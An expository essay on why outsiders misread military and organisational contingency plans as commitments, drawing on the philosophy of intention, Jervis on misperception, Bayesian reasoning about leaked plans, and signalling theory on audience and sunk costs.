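# When Contingency Plans Are Read as Commitments

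## What a contingency plan says and how it is misread

A contingency plan is a set of actions that an organisation prepares for an event that may never happen. If the event does happen, the organisation can still decide not to use the plan. Armies write such plans for invasions, hospitals for power cuts and central banks for runs on the currency. Companies that build advanced AI systems have recently begun to write them too, for dangerous capabilities in their products and for attacks on their own computers. Most plans stay within the planning office, but some reach outsiders, who often read them as firmer than the writers intended.

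A complete contingency plan specifies the event that triggers it, the prepared actions, the resources those actions need, and the person or body with the authority to decide whether to go ahead. Planners often leave out the decider because everyone in the office knows who it is. Yet a plan differs from a commitment because the decider is still free not to act. Preparation creates an option, meaning an action that is available but that nobody has yet decided or promised to take.

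A defence ministry's plan for an attack on an ally's port might include the line "If the port is attacked, two brigades deploy within ten days." A brigade is a few thousand soldiers. The line includes a trigger, but a loose one, since it is unclear whether a single drone or sabotage by unknown divers would count as an attack. It includes the action and the brigades, but not the ferries and trains that would carry them, or who would decide to send them. The present tense "deploy" makes the decider easy to leave out, because English uses the same form for timetables, rules and instructions. Written out in full, the line might be: "If the port comes under attack and the cabinet decides to respond, the army could have two brigades there within ten days, provided that the ferries are free and the railway is open."

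### Five readings of one sentence

Someone who sees only the short version can take it to mean that the cabinet has already decided to fight for the port and has only to set a date. The ally may take it as a promise, and would then have a grievance if the brigades stayed at home.

Planners choose events for the damage they would do as well as for their likelihood, and a ministry with a plan for an attack on the port may well have another for an earthquake. A newspaper reader may still read the opening clause as a forecast, reasoning that the ministry would hardly plan for an attack unless it expected one.

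People can easily read "ten days" as a guarantee of performance. The figure may come from a full exercise, from a staff calculation that assumed every ferry was in service, or from what a minister once asked for. The line also doesn't make clear whether the ten days start at the attack or at the cabinet's decision, which could come a week later.

Finally, readers can mistake the line for an order that leaves leaders no choice. On this reading, if the attack comes, both brigades must go to the port, whatever the cabinet prefers.

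These readings are independent. A fire service that guarantees it can reach the airport in three minutes need not be forecasting a crash, and a commander can receive an order he thinks he cannot carry out. But people also combine them. An ally who reads the line as a promise will probably read the ten days as part of it.

### A recipe is not yet an intention

An intention turns a plan on file into something its owner means to do. The most influential modern account of intention comes from the American philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* and earlier work. Bratman treats an intention about the future as a commitment that settles a question in advance. People need such commitments because deliberation takes time and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He then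 stops weighing whether to go and considers how to get to the airport, ruling out the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend.

Prior intentions are commitments, but Bratman writes that they "are not irrevocable". A person who comes to believe that he cannot do what he intended has to reconsider. Smaller surprises, such as theatre tickets that cost more than he expected, give him an occasion to reconsider but don't require it. Reconsidering has drawbacks because he has built other arrangements around the intention, so he can reasonably carry out an intention that he would have dropped had he reconsidered it. People vary a good deal in how readily they reconsider. Piotr Makowski's *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016) quotes Bratman's contrast between a person who reconsiders at any slight divergence from what he expected and one who would do so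 only for something like an earthquake.

In this literature the word "plan" usually means something its owner has already adopted. Bratman calls plans "intentions writ large", a phrase Makowski also quotes. A ministry means nearly the opposite by a contingency plan, and this double use of the word probably accounts for some of the misreading. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) had to separate the two senses in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, when they designed an architecture for an artificial agent. They kept the word "plan" for plans the agent has adopted and called the others plans-as-recipes. These are stored in a plan library, which holds the agent's beliefs about which actions would have which effects under which conditions. A contingency plan starts in the library, as knowledge of how to do something the ministry has not yet decided to do.

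Even where an intention exists, the planner may not hold the plan's details fixed. In a later essay, *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) imagines a student who keeps to the plan of earning a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. Similarly, a government might stay resolved to defend the port but replace the two brigades with a squadron of aircraft. An ally who took the brigades themselves as the commitment would think it had been deserted, though only the means had changed.

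All this concerns individuals, whereas a ministry is an organisation. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a founding paper on how governments misjudge each other, Robert Jervis (1968) warned that scholars can apply psychological findings to organisations only with great care. He described a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and added that these are usually not specific, well-developed plans. Often a government does not know what it would do. So a state can have a detailed plan for the port without having formed any intention about it, or firmly intend to defend the port without having a written plan.

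### What the "if" does

Some readers skip the condition at the start of the sentence. Others treat it as a loophole that makes the commitment only partial. Luca Ferrero (2009) gives reasons to avoid both readings in *Conditional Intentions*.

He begins with an ambiguity in "I will do it if C happens". The speaker may be predicting that he will form the intention if C happens, or expressing an intention he already has to act if it does. A minister who tells a journalist "if they attacked the port, I suppose we would send troops" is predicting what his own government would do, whereas one who says "we will send troops if they attack", and means it, has already taken a position.

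That position binds him at once. Ferrero argues that a person with a conditional intention must take the steps needed to be ready before the condition comes about. He may not hold the intention while believing that he would be unable to act on it, and he must keep it consistent with his other intentions. In these respects, a conditional intention is as strong as an unconditional one, though it covers fewer circumstances. A statement or act that binds someone in this way is a conditional commitment, which AI companies often call an "if-then commitment".

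A conditional commitment limits what a government can consistently do in ways that a contingency plan does not. If a government really intends to send two brigades after an attack on the port, it cannot sell the ferries they would need. It is either confused or deceitful if it also commits the same brigades to a distant frontier when both crises might come in the same week. Its planning staff can write a plan for each crisis using the same brigades without inconsistency, and doing so is ordinary prudence.

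There is also a stage between recipe and intention. In one of Ferrero's examples, which come from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Donna Anna thinks, "If Don Giovanni killed my father, I'll kill Don Giovanni", but wants to sleep on it. She has judged what would be best on the reasons considered so far but has not yet formed the intention to do it. A staff paper recommending a response is at much the same stage before the cabinet meets.

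Ferrero's discussion of what Bratman calls precautionary plans is relevant to the forecast reading. Masetto, a peasant in the opera, intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto would much prefer that the occasion never arose, and he can work to prevent it while staying ready. If he prevents it, his intention becomes moot, and he has neither carried it out nor broken it. In elementary logic, by contrast, a statement of the form "if C, then A" is true whenever C is false. If intentions worked the same way, a government could fulfil its intention to defend the port by giving the port away. Ferrero replies that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and that nobody achieves the intended action merely because the condition can no longer arise.

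Conditions also come in two sorts: some make an action possible, and others give a reason to choose it. Donna Elvira uses both when she sings that she will tear out Don Giovanni's heart if she finds him and if he does not return to her. Finding him would make the revenge possible, and his staying away would make her choose it. In the port plan, the attack and the cabinet's approval determine when the army should go, while the ferries and the railway determine whether it can. People who treat "ten days" as a guarantee have usually overlooked its dependence on the ferries. Ferrero cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that a speaker who mentions an enabling condition is warning his audience that he is more likely to fail than they might think, a warning that planners don't give when they leave such conditions out.

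Ferrero holds that almost every intention carries unstated conditions, even one announced with "no matter what", and this applies to the order that leaves no choice. Suppose the brigades are already at sea when the explosion at the port turns out to have been an accident at a fuel depot. A government that meant to respond to an attack would turn them round. Some philosophers reject these unstated conditions and argue that a plain intention never meant "no matter what" in the first place, but on their view too the government would recall the brigades.

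Kirk Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, defines a conditional intention as "a commitment to a contingency plan". This definition separates the plan from the commitment, which someone has to add. Ludwig also requires that the person be able to find out, without undue difficulty, whether the condition holds. A condition such as sabotage by unknown divers might fail that test, and then nobody could tell whether it was time to act.

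### Predictions, threats and promises

A promise, unlike an intention, is made to someone. A government that intends to defend an ally's port and then changes its mind may be irresolute, but if it promised to defend the port, it has wronged the ally. A threat is also made to someone, but it announces something the recipient does not want, in order to change what he does, so he has no complaint if the government doesn't carry it out. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, which turns out to be true or false. The line about the port can be a promise to the port's owner and a threat to anyone who might attack it if the government says it in public, but it is neither while it sits in a locked safe, because nobody has addressed it to anyone.

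The differences show most clearly if the attack comes and no brigade moves.

| What the sentence was | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A contingency plan | The leaders left an option unused |
| An intention to send the brigades in any case | The government changed its mind |
| A conditional intention | The government gave up its resolve, perhaps for good reason |
| A prediction | The forecaster was wrong |
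| A threat | The attacker called a bluff |
| A promise | The government broke its word, unless the ally had released it |

It is less clear when a conditional promise begins to bind. Ferrero reports that the philosopher Dorothy Edgington thinks a conditional command has force only once its condition is true, and that she suggests extending this account to promises. On that account, an ally could hardly object if the government sold its ferries in peacetime, since the government would not yet have promised anything. An ally that had arranged its own defences around the two brigades would disagree, and many lawyers and moral philosophers treat such reliance as a source of obligation.

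### Who reads the plan

People can read the same words and come away with different beliefs because, Jervis argued, decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold. They do so more strongly when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of the theory. A line in a plan that does not say who decides is highly ambiguous. Jervis drew partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis did not think this tendency irrational, because evidence about another state's intentions nearly always allows several interpretations, some of it may be deception, and no general rule shows which interpreter is right.

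Jervis wrote about decision-makers in general and did not rank audiences. Still, what each audience has at stake suggests which way it will lean:

- **Allies** need to know whether help will come, and they have their own forces to arrange. They lean towards the promise, and towards the guarantee that makes the promise useful.
- **Rivals** lean towards the decision. A rival that wrongly treats a decision as a mere option may lose a war, whereas the opposite mistake costs it some unnecessary precautions, or so it may suppose. A rival that already believes the ministry aggressive will take the talk of an attack on the port as a pretext.
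- **The public** usually meets a plan through a leak or a headline, which tends to drop the condition. It may then see a forecast of war or a decision to fight one, or, if the news is meant to soothe, a guarantee of safety.
- **The planner's own leaders** know that they have made no promise, but in a crisis they may have hours to act and one worked-out course of action on the table. They lean towards the order, and towards trusting the ten days.

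These are only tendencies. A rival may dismiss a real decision as a bluff, and an ally may doubt a real promise if its protector has let it down before. Mistaking a commitment for an option can do as much harm as the errors described above.

### When the firm reading is right

A plan can contain commitments, and it is then correct to read them as such. The line about the port might appear in an annex to a defence treaty. The cabinet might have adopted it, which would make it a conditional intention in Ferrero's sense. It might be a standing instruction to a commander who can move without asking, in which case the leaders made their decision when they signed it. A government can also make an option firmer long after the planners wrote it, by making a public pledge that would be damaging to break or by spending heavily on preparations. Theorists of signalling call the first tying hands and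 the second sinking costs.

Joint plans need careful reading because they can be binding even when every clause is conditional. *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* (2024) develops the view that a shared intention is a combination of individual conditional ones, and specifies the properties these must have to be genuine commitments. On a view of this kind, two governments that are each resolved to defend the port if the other does are doing more than keeping their options open. There is a danger that each will wait for the other to move first, but an outsider would be wrong to conclude from the "ifs" that neither is committed.

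Contingency plans often contain both options and commitments. Forty pages of options may include one sentence in which a minister pledges to consult an ally within a day of any attack. The ally is entitled to hold the minister to that pledge, even though the troop movements described around it are not promises.

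## How much a plan reveals about intentions

Outsiders who obtain a plan can seldom ask its owner what it is for, so they have to infer the intention from the document. Suppose a government obtains a neighbour's plan for invading it, and its experts are sure the plan is genuine. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much the government should raise its estimate of the chance that the neighbour means to attack.

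The government needs a prior, which is the probability it gave to an intended attack before it saw the plan. It also needs the chance that the neighbour would have such a plan if it did intend to attack, and the chance that the neighbour would have one anyway. That last chance can go by the name of the background rate of planning. The rule combines them like this:

probability of intent, given the plan = (prior × chance of a plan with intent) ÷ (prior × chance of a plan with intent + (1 − prior) × background rate)

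Suppose a government starts with a 5% belief that another state intends to attack, and puts the chance that a state with that intent has a plan at 0.95, since few states attack without planning. If planning staffs write plans for most things, the background rate, meaning the chance of a plan without intent, might be 0.8. Discovering a plan then raises the government's belief from 5% to about 6% (0.0475 ÷ (0.0475 + 0.76)). If the government thinks states rarely plan for attacks they don't intend, it might put the background rate at 0.1, and its belief would rise to about 33% (0.0475 ÷ (0.0475 + 0.095)).

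The same arithmetic is easier to follow as a count. Imagine 2,000 neighbours, of whom 100 intend to attack and 1,900 do not.

| What the observer assumes | Intend to attack and have a plan | Have a plan but no such intention | Share of plan-holders who intend to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffs plan for most things (0.8) | 95 | 1,520 | about 6% |
| States plan only what they intend (0.1) | 95 | 190 | about 33% |

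These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is mainly about the background rate, or how often peaceful neighbours have such plans. If a neighbour that intended to attack were certain to have a plan, rather than 95% likely, the probability of an attack would rise only from 6% to 6.2%. To conclude that an attack is more likely than not, the government would have to believe that fewer than 5% of peaceful neighbours had such a plan.

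How the plan came to light also matters. A state probably guards a plan it means to use more closely than one it has filed and forgotten. If that care makes the plan half as likely to leak, and the background rate is 0.8, then a leak should lower the government's estimate from 5% to about 3%.

Historians can't look up the background rate, because they would have to sort old plans by whether the owners meant to use them. Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even with all the records open. The outcome of one case doesn't settle much either, because if no attack comes, the observer who put the chance of war at 33% can fairly reply that she thought peace twice as likely.

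Jervis thought that decision-makers would not necessarily gain by correcting their tendency to see other states as more hostile than they are, because missing an attack usually does more harm than taking needless precautions. If mobilising does a tenth as much harm as a surprise attack would, and would prevent the harm from the attack, the government should mobilise whenever the probability of attack is above 10%. The same plan should therefore lead a government to mobilise if it puts that probability at 33%, but not if it puts it at 6%.

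### Why observers trust a leaked plan

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence that states use about each other into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. Honest and dishonest governments can both send one, so it is not credible in itself. Later formal models examine how the burden or risk of sending a signal can make it believable. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to what the other state can or will do, and therefore hard to fake. Trains full of ammunition heading for the frontier are an index of an army's readiness to an observer who thinks no state would send them just for show.

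Readers discount a plan that a ministry publishes because the ministry is using it to send a signal. They trust a secret plan that gets out more, because officials wrote it for colleagues who would have to use it and had no reason to mislead foreign readers they never expected to have. The American war plans that the *Chicago Tribune* printed in December 1941 had this kind of authority.

The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it doesn't establish what the plan is evidence of. A genuine plan is good evidence of how many ferries the staff thinks it needs and which roads it thinks will hold up. It is good evidence of the leaders' intentions only if the staff writes such plans mainly when the leaders intend to use them, so the reader still has to consider the background rate. An intelligence service can spend months proving a document authentic and learn little about whether anyone means to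 act on it.

Deceivers also learn which evidence their enemies trust. Jervis notes that the Germans and the Japanese sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors, who could then mislead foreign governments while believing what they said. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a dead man as a Royal Marines officer and put his body into the sea off Spain with letters suggesting that the Allies would land in Greece, when they were about to invade Sicily. German intelligence believed the letters, largely because they looked like private correspondence it was not meant to see.

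### When a staff paper looks like national policy

An observer who sets the background rate at 0.1 assumes that a government's planners write only what its leaders want. Jervis suspected that observers make this assumption too easily. He proposed that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They underestimate how much of another state's policy comes from internal bargaining, misunderstanding, or subordinates who ignore their instructions.

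He attributes this to outsiders knowing little about how another state makes its policies. They see the finished policy and look for a rational purpose behind it, even though they know that such an account would not explain their own policies. He mentions similar findings in domestic settings. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined, and each side in labour disputes tended to think that a distant headquarters controlled the other.

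In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked one another. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy, so each grew more suspicious. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, one of the minority of Japanese leaders who favoured doing so.

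A planning office is an even less reliable guide to the whole government's intentions than a foreign ministry, because a foreign minister's job includes speaking for the state, while planners draft for contingencies that ministers may never have discussed. Any government with a planning staff knows this. It would put its own background rate, the chance that it would have a plan without intending to carry it out, near 0.8, but may still put a rival's at 0.1.

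A government could catch inconsistencies in how it reads contingency plans by asking how a rival would read its own. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen rarely do this. They generally believe their own intentions are clear, especially when those intentions are not expansionist, so they seldom look at their actions through an adversary's eyes. He remarks that one would expect every policy paper to include a section on how significant audiences would see each alternative. The same section would be worth adding to a contingency plan, particularly since Jervis also hypothesizes that people who have spent a long time drawing up a plan tend to think its message will be obvious to everyone else.

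Jervis offered these ideas as hypotheses with historical examples. He did not measure the effects or count the cases in which observers thought a rival more disorganised than it was. He also accepted that a foreign office often does speak for its government. Some states may control their planners so closely that 0.1 is closer to the truth, and an observer who knows how a particular staff gets its tasks should rely on that knowledge over any general rule.

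### Secrecy and apparent quality

Secrecy can also add to a document's authority by making its contents seem better. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this on judgements about American foreign policy. In one, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information when the experimenters described it as secret.

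Another experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the State Department's paper favoured intervention and the paper from the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, opposed it. The experimenters told some participants that the State Department's paper was the classified one, and others that the council's was. Swapping the label separated the effect of secrecy from the merits of the argument. On average, participants rated a paper's information as better when they believed the paper had been secret.

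In the remaining experiment, participants read a 1978 council memo on selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some that it had been secret until recently and others that it had always been public. They wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that those who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions wiser.

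*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) reports a small effect of secrecy on perceived quality, with mean ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. A difference of about half a point would not convince a reader who thinks staffs plan for everything that they plan only what their leaders intend.

The participants may also not have been making a mistake. The psychologists allowed that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic matters. One reader who commented on Schneier (2013), *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, argued that officials write more frankly when they don't expect publication. Another added that someone writing a secret paper can use every public source and others besides. On this view, participants may have trusted the public paper less because they saw it as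 public relations, and comparing the two labels cannot distinguish this from trusting the secret paper more. One commenter noted that the researchers had deliberately chosen obscure topics because people already have views on familiar ones. The effect may therefore be weaker for a plan about a country that readers follow closely.

For contingency plans, the more serious limit is that participants rated quality rather than intention. A reader can think a plan's figures are excellent without believing that the cabinet has decided anything. The experiments apply most directly to readers who take "ten days" as a guarantee, since secrecy might make the staff's estimate look sounder than it is.

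No direct replication of the three experiments appears to exist. A related study, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), uses two survey experiments with nationally representative samples to argue that when unnamed officials selectively reveal secrets about a military action, people infer that the policy is succeeding and support it more. This is some evidence that partial secrecy reassures the public, though the study changed who was speaking and measured support for force. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) relays the suggestion that the effect occurred after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, when people who normally doubted American officials believed the same officials' private writings without question.

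### Detail and imagination

Reading a plan for an invasion also makes people picture one. John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) is the standard study of how this affects judgement. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In a second experiment, people who had imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team thought it more likely to earn a place in a major end-of-season game than people who had imagined a bad season did. Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes easily to mind.

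Later experiments supported the effect but found that it can reverse. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, came to think they were more likely to catch it. Students who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, came to think it less likely. By analogy, a page about burning cranes and ships sinking at their moorings might make an attack on a port seem more likely to a reader, while forty pages of railway tonnages might make it seem less likely.

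Detail can also make a scenario seem more probable, an effect Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether 115 professional analysts followed this rule. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.47% for the combined events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers.) The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

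A contingency plan opens with a trigger, and each step gives the reader a reason to expect the next. But if a plan assumes five steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 17% chance of happening. Planners include the steps because they need to work out practical details, such as how many trains to order, and a reader can easily mistake the resulting story for a likely one.

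Each analyst in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. But people who see both versions often do. Of 142 students who read a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Other researchers have reproduced this result many times, and they now disagree mostly about what it means. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many participants take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". If so, those participants are giving a sensible answer to a different question.

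The wording of a question can greatly affect how well people answer it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in a question about heart attacks among men in a health survey, 65% of the answers were wrong. When they asked instead how many men out of a hundred, 25% were wrong. Someone holding a captured plan can likewise ask how many out of a hundred governments with a similar plan went on to attack.

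The experiments on secrecy and those on imagination and detail make it plausible that a secret, vivid and detailed plan will impress readers too much. But none of them gave people a contingency plan and asked what its owner intended, so they do not show how large the effect would be, or whether professional analysts of a rival's forces would react as students do. A direct test would give participants the same plan with and without a secret label and with more or less detail, then ask how likely the owner was to act and how many states with no intention of acting would have written it.

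The detail in a plan can be evidence of intent. Working out berths and train paths takes months, and a staff with forty plans to maintain will not do it for all of them. A very thorough plan therefore suggests that somebody gave it priority, which is a reason to raise the estimate of intent a little. Thoroughness does not show that events will follow the plan.

### What should move a careful reader

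In April 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. The early part of the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, and the invasion surprised both countries. Jervis concludes that the longer two routes run together, the more information an observer needs to tell which one a ship is on. Planners do much of the same work whether a plan will be carried out next month or never, so their maps and timetables reveal little about intentions. The useful evidence comes from the steps that differ between the two cases.

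Funding is an early but rather weak sign that a government intends to carry out a plan. Governments fund only some of their plans, so a budget line is some evidence of intent, but ferries bought for an invasion can also carry relief supplies after an earthquake. The evidence is stronger if the money bought something that would be useless for other purposes.

Exercises are ambiguous for a similar reason, because armies hold them to stay in practice. An exercise that takes place every September adds almost nothing to what a plan reveals about intentions. An exercise reveals more if it is out of season or much larger than usual, or if units do not return to base afterward.

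Deployed supplies are stronger evidence of intent than a plan, especially when they are costly to keep in place or don't last. In January 2022 Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the Ukrainian border. Stored red cells keep for about six weeks, so an army has little reason to send them forward just to keep a plan up to date. Suppose such a move is six times as likely from a state that intends to attack as from one that does not. An observer who put the probability of that intention at 6% after finding the plan would then raise it to about 27%. She should not multiply the odds again for the field hospital and the fuel, because an army that sends any of the three forward, for whatever reason, will usually send the others.

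How much a date in a plan reveals depends on what it marks. Military plans usually count from an unspecified D-Day, which fixes the sequence but leaves the start open. A calendar date shows that someone has at least thought about when to act. In April 1939 the German high command ordered preparations that would allow an attack on Poland at any time from 1 September. That date was a deadline for being ready. Germany did attack that day, but someone reading the order in April could not have told from the date alone whether Hitler had finally decided to attack.

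A signature may be the most informative feature or may add nothing, depending on who signed and what it authorises. A chief of staff who signs a plan is usually certifying that it would work. A head of government who signs an order to begin has decided to act, which the plan left open. An observer who already imagines the other state as a single disciplined body can easily confuse the two kinds of signature.

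## How signals create commitment

A head of government can turn an option into a commitment without signing anything. Moving supplies or showing the plan to an ally may be enough, because such steps can change what she will want to do when the crisis comes. The American economist Thomas Schelling, whose books of 1960 and 1966 shaped the theory of such steps, stressed that words alone prove little. Anyone can say "we will defend the port," so a listener has reason to believe it only if defending the port will be in the speaker's interest after the attack, when she must choose between going to war and breaking her word.

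Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev separates two questions that such doubts conflate: whether a leader really would carry out a commitment, and whether the opponent believes she would. He calls a commitment credible if the leader would carry it out, whatever the opponent believes. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, he would not have fought if the French had resisted, but the French thought he would. In 1939 Britain and France were committed to fight, but this did not prevent war. A step that makes a plan firmer can therefore change either what the leader would do or what other people think she would do.

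### One leader's arithmetic

Suppose a rival threatens to seize the ally's port, and the leader whose staff wrote the plan for the two brigades has to decide whether to fight for it. She values keeping the port out of the rival's hands at 100. She has a 0.5 chance of winning and expects losses of 60 from the war, win or lose. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10 to her. Backing down is worth 0, because she loses the port but avoids the losses of war. She therefore backs down, and a rival that knows this will ignore her threats.

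Slantchev's condition for a credible threat, in words, is that the leader fights if

chance of winning × value of the prize − cost of war > −(cost of backing down)

which is the same as

value of the prize > (cost of war − cost of backing down) ÷ chance of winning

Backing down costs this leader nothing, so she would fight only for a port worth more than 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120.

Now suppose she promises on television to defend the port, and that voters and allies would impose a penalty of 20 if she broke her word. This penalty is called an audience cost. Fighting is still worth −10, but backing down is now worth −20, so she fights. She would now fight if the port were worth anything over 80 to her. The promise has tied her hands, as it would have with any penalty above 10. Committing herself to a fight worth −10 can make sense because the rival might give way, which would leave her with the port.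 On these figures, the promise is worth making if the chance of the rival giving way is greater than one in eleven.

If she spends 20 on a naval display instead, the money is gone whatever happens next. Fighting is then worth −30 and backing down −20, so she backs down, just as she would have without the display. The rival can infer only that she values the port at more than 20, since a leader who valued it at 15 would not spend 20 on a display even if she were sure of keeping the port. That is still far below 120.

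### Why leaders tie their hands, and the danger

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) made audience costs central to the study of crises. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows the longer the confrontation lasts. Once a crisis has begun in the model, visible military strength has no direct effect on who backs down, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* notes that researchers still disagree about whether audience costs exist.

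*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs. In Fearon's equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

The port example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose the rival resists a believable threat one time in four and otherwise gives way. A sunk cost can prove that a leader is willing to fight only if it exceeds what any unwilling leader could expect to gain from the threat. A leader who values the port at 120, and is just on the edge of fighting, can expect 0.75 × 120 = 90 from making the threat, so the signal has to cost 90. Our leader, who values the port at 100, could expect only 75 from a bluff and so makes no threat. A leader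 who values the port at 160 expects 125 from the threat and comes out 35 ahead after paying 90 for the signal.

If they can tie their hands instead, the signal itself takes nothing from either leader's payoff, because the penalty falls only on a leader who backs down, and neither will. The leader at 160 keeps the whole 125. The leader at 100 now makes the threat too, and expects 72.5 from it. Both are better off, but the leader at 100, who would have stayed silent before, now has a one-in-four chance of having to fight a war worth −10 to her. Slantchev calls this kind of outcome "war with regret." The gamble was reasonable when she took it, but once the rival has resisted, she would much rather undo it.

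A penalty of 20 would not stop everyone from bluffing. A leader who values the port at 60 would still rather back down (−20) than fight (−30), and might make the threat hoping that the rival gives way. If the rival still resists one time in four, a penalty of 52 is enough to deter every bluffer. Only leaders who value the port at less than 16 would then back down, and they would lose on average by bluffing. In Fearon's model, leaders can create a penalty as large as they need. Slantchev doubts that real leaders can, because they would have to mind wounded national honour more than the deaths and destruction of a war. Fearon himself found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not hold in every actual crisis.

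Sunk costs can make war less likely even when they are too small to prove a challenger's resolve. In an example from Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), a challenger who is unwilling to fight gains 10 if the defender gives way. If escalating costs him 11, he loses even when the bluff works, so he never bluffs. If it costs him 7, a successful bluff leaves him 3, so he sometimes bluffs. The defender then needs to resist only 15% of the time to limit bluffing, compared with half the time when threats are free. War becomes roughly a third as likely, even though she still does not know which kind of challenger she faces.

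### Military preparations do both jobs

Fearon gave troop mobilisation as an example of a sunk cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that armies mobilise mainly to improve their chances of winning. Mobilisation sinks costs because the government pays for it whatever happens, but it also ties the government's hands by making war more attractive relative to backing down.

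Suppose the leader makes no promise but spends 20 on putting fuel and ammunition near the port, which raises her chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. Fighting is now worth 65 − 60 − 20 = −15 and backing down is worth −20, so she fights. The naval display also cost 20, but it did not change her decision because it did not help her win. Without a promise, she fights only if her chance of winning is above 0.6, because the port is worth 100 and the war costs 60.

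The depot also lowers the rival's expected payoff from war, which a televised promise can't do. If the rival also values the port at 100 and would lose 40 by fighting, war was worth 10 to it when its chance of winning was 0.5. At a 0.35 chance, war is worth −5, so the rival does better to give up its claim. According to Slantchev's lecture notes, mobilisation can in this way undo the commitment of an opponent who would otherwise have fought.

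In his 2005 model, leaders can also bluff with military moves in equilibrium, unlike in Fearon's models. And a leader who doesn't know how much the port matters to the rival may send enough supplies to commit herself but too few to make the rival back off. Both sides then prefer war to giving way, though each might have given way before the build-up.

### Costs that come later or come back

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Kai Quek (2020) observes that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when a government bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. A government bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterwards, and an audience cost later, only if it fails to follow through. Quek varies these two features separately and gets two more mechanisms. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the government does. Reducible costs fall due immediately,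 but the government can recover at least part of them by following through.

The table applies all four to the leader with a port worth 100, with a cost of 20 each time.

| Signal | What she pays | Fighting is worth | Backing down is worth | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −10 | 0 | Backs down |
| Sunk cost | 20 now, whatever happens | −30 | −20 | Backs down |
| Audience cost | 20 later, only if she backs down | −10 | −20 | Fights |
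| Installment costs | 20 later, whatever happens | −30 | −20 | Backs down |
| Reducible costs | 20 now, with 15 back if she fights | −15 | −20 | Fights |

An example of a reducible cost is a deposit on chartered ferries, which the owners deduct from the fare if the brigades sail and keep if they don't. The deposit binds the leader because keeping the brigades at home would waste the money.

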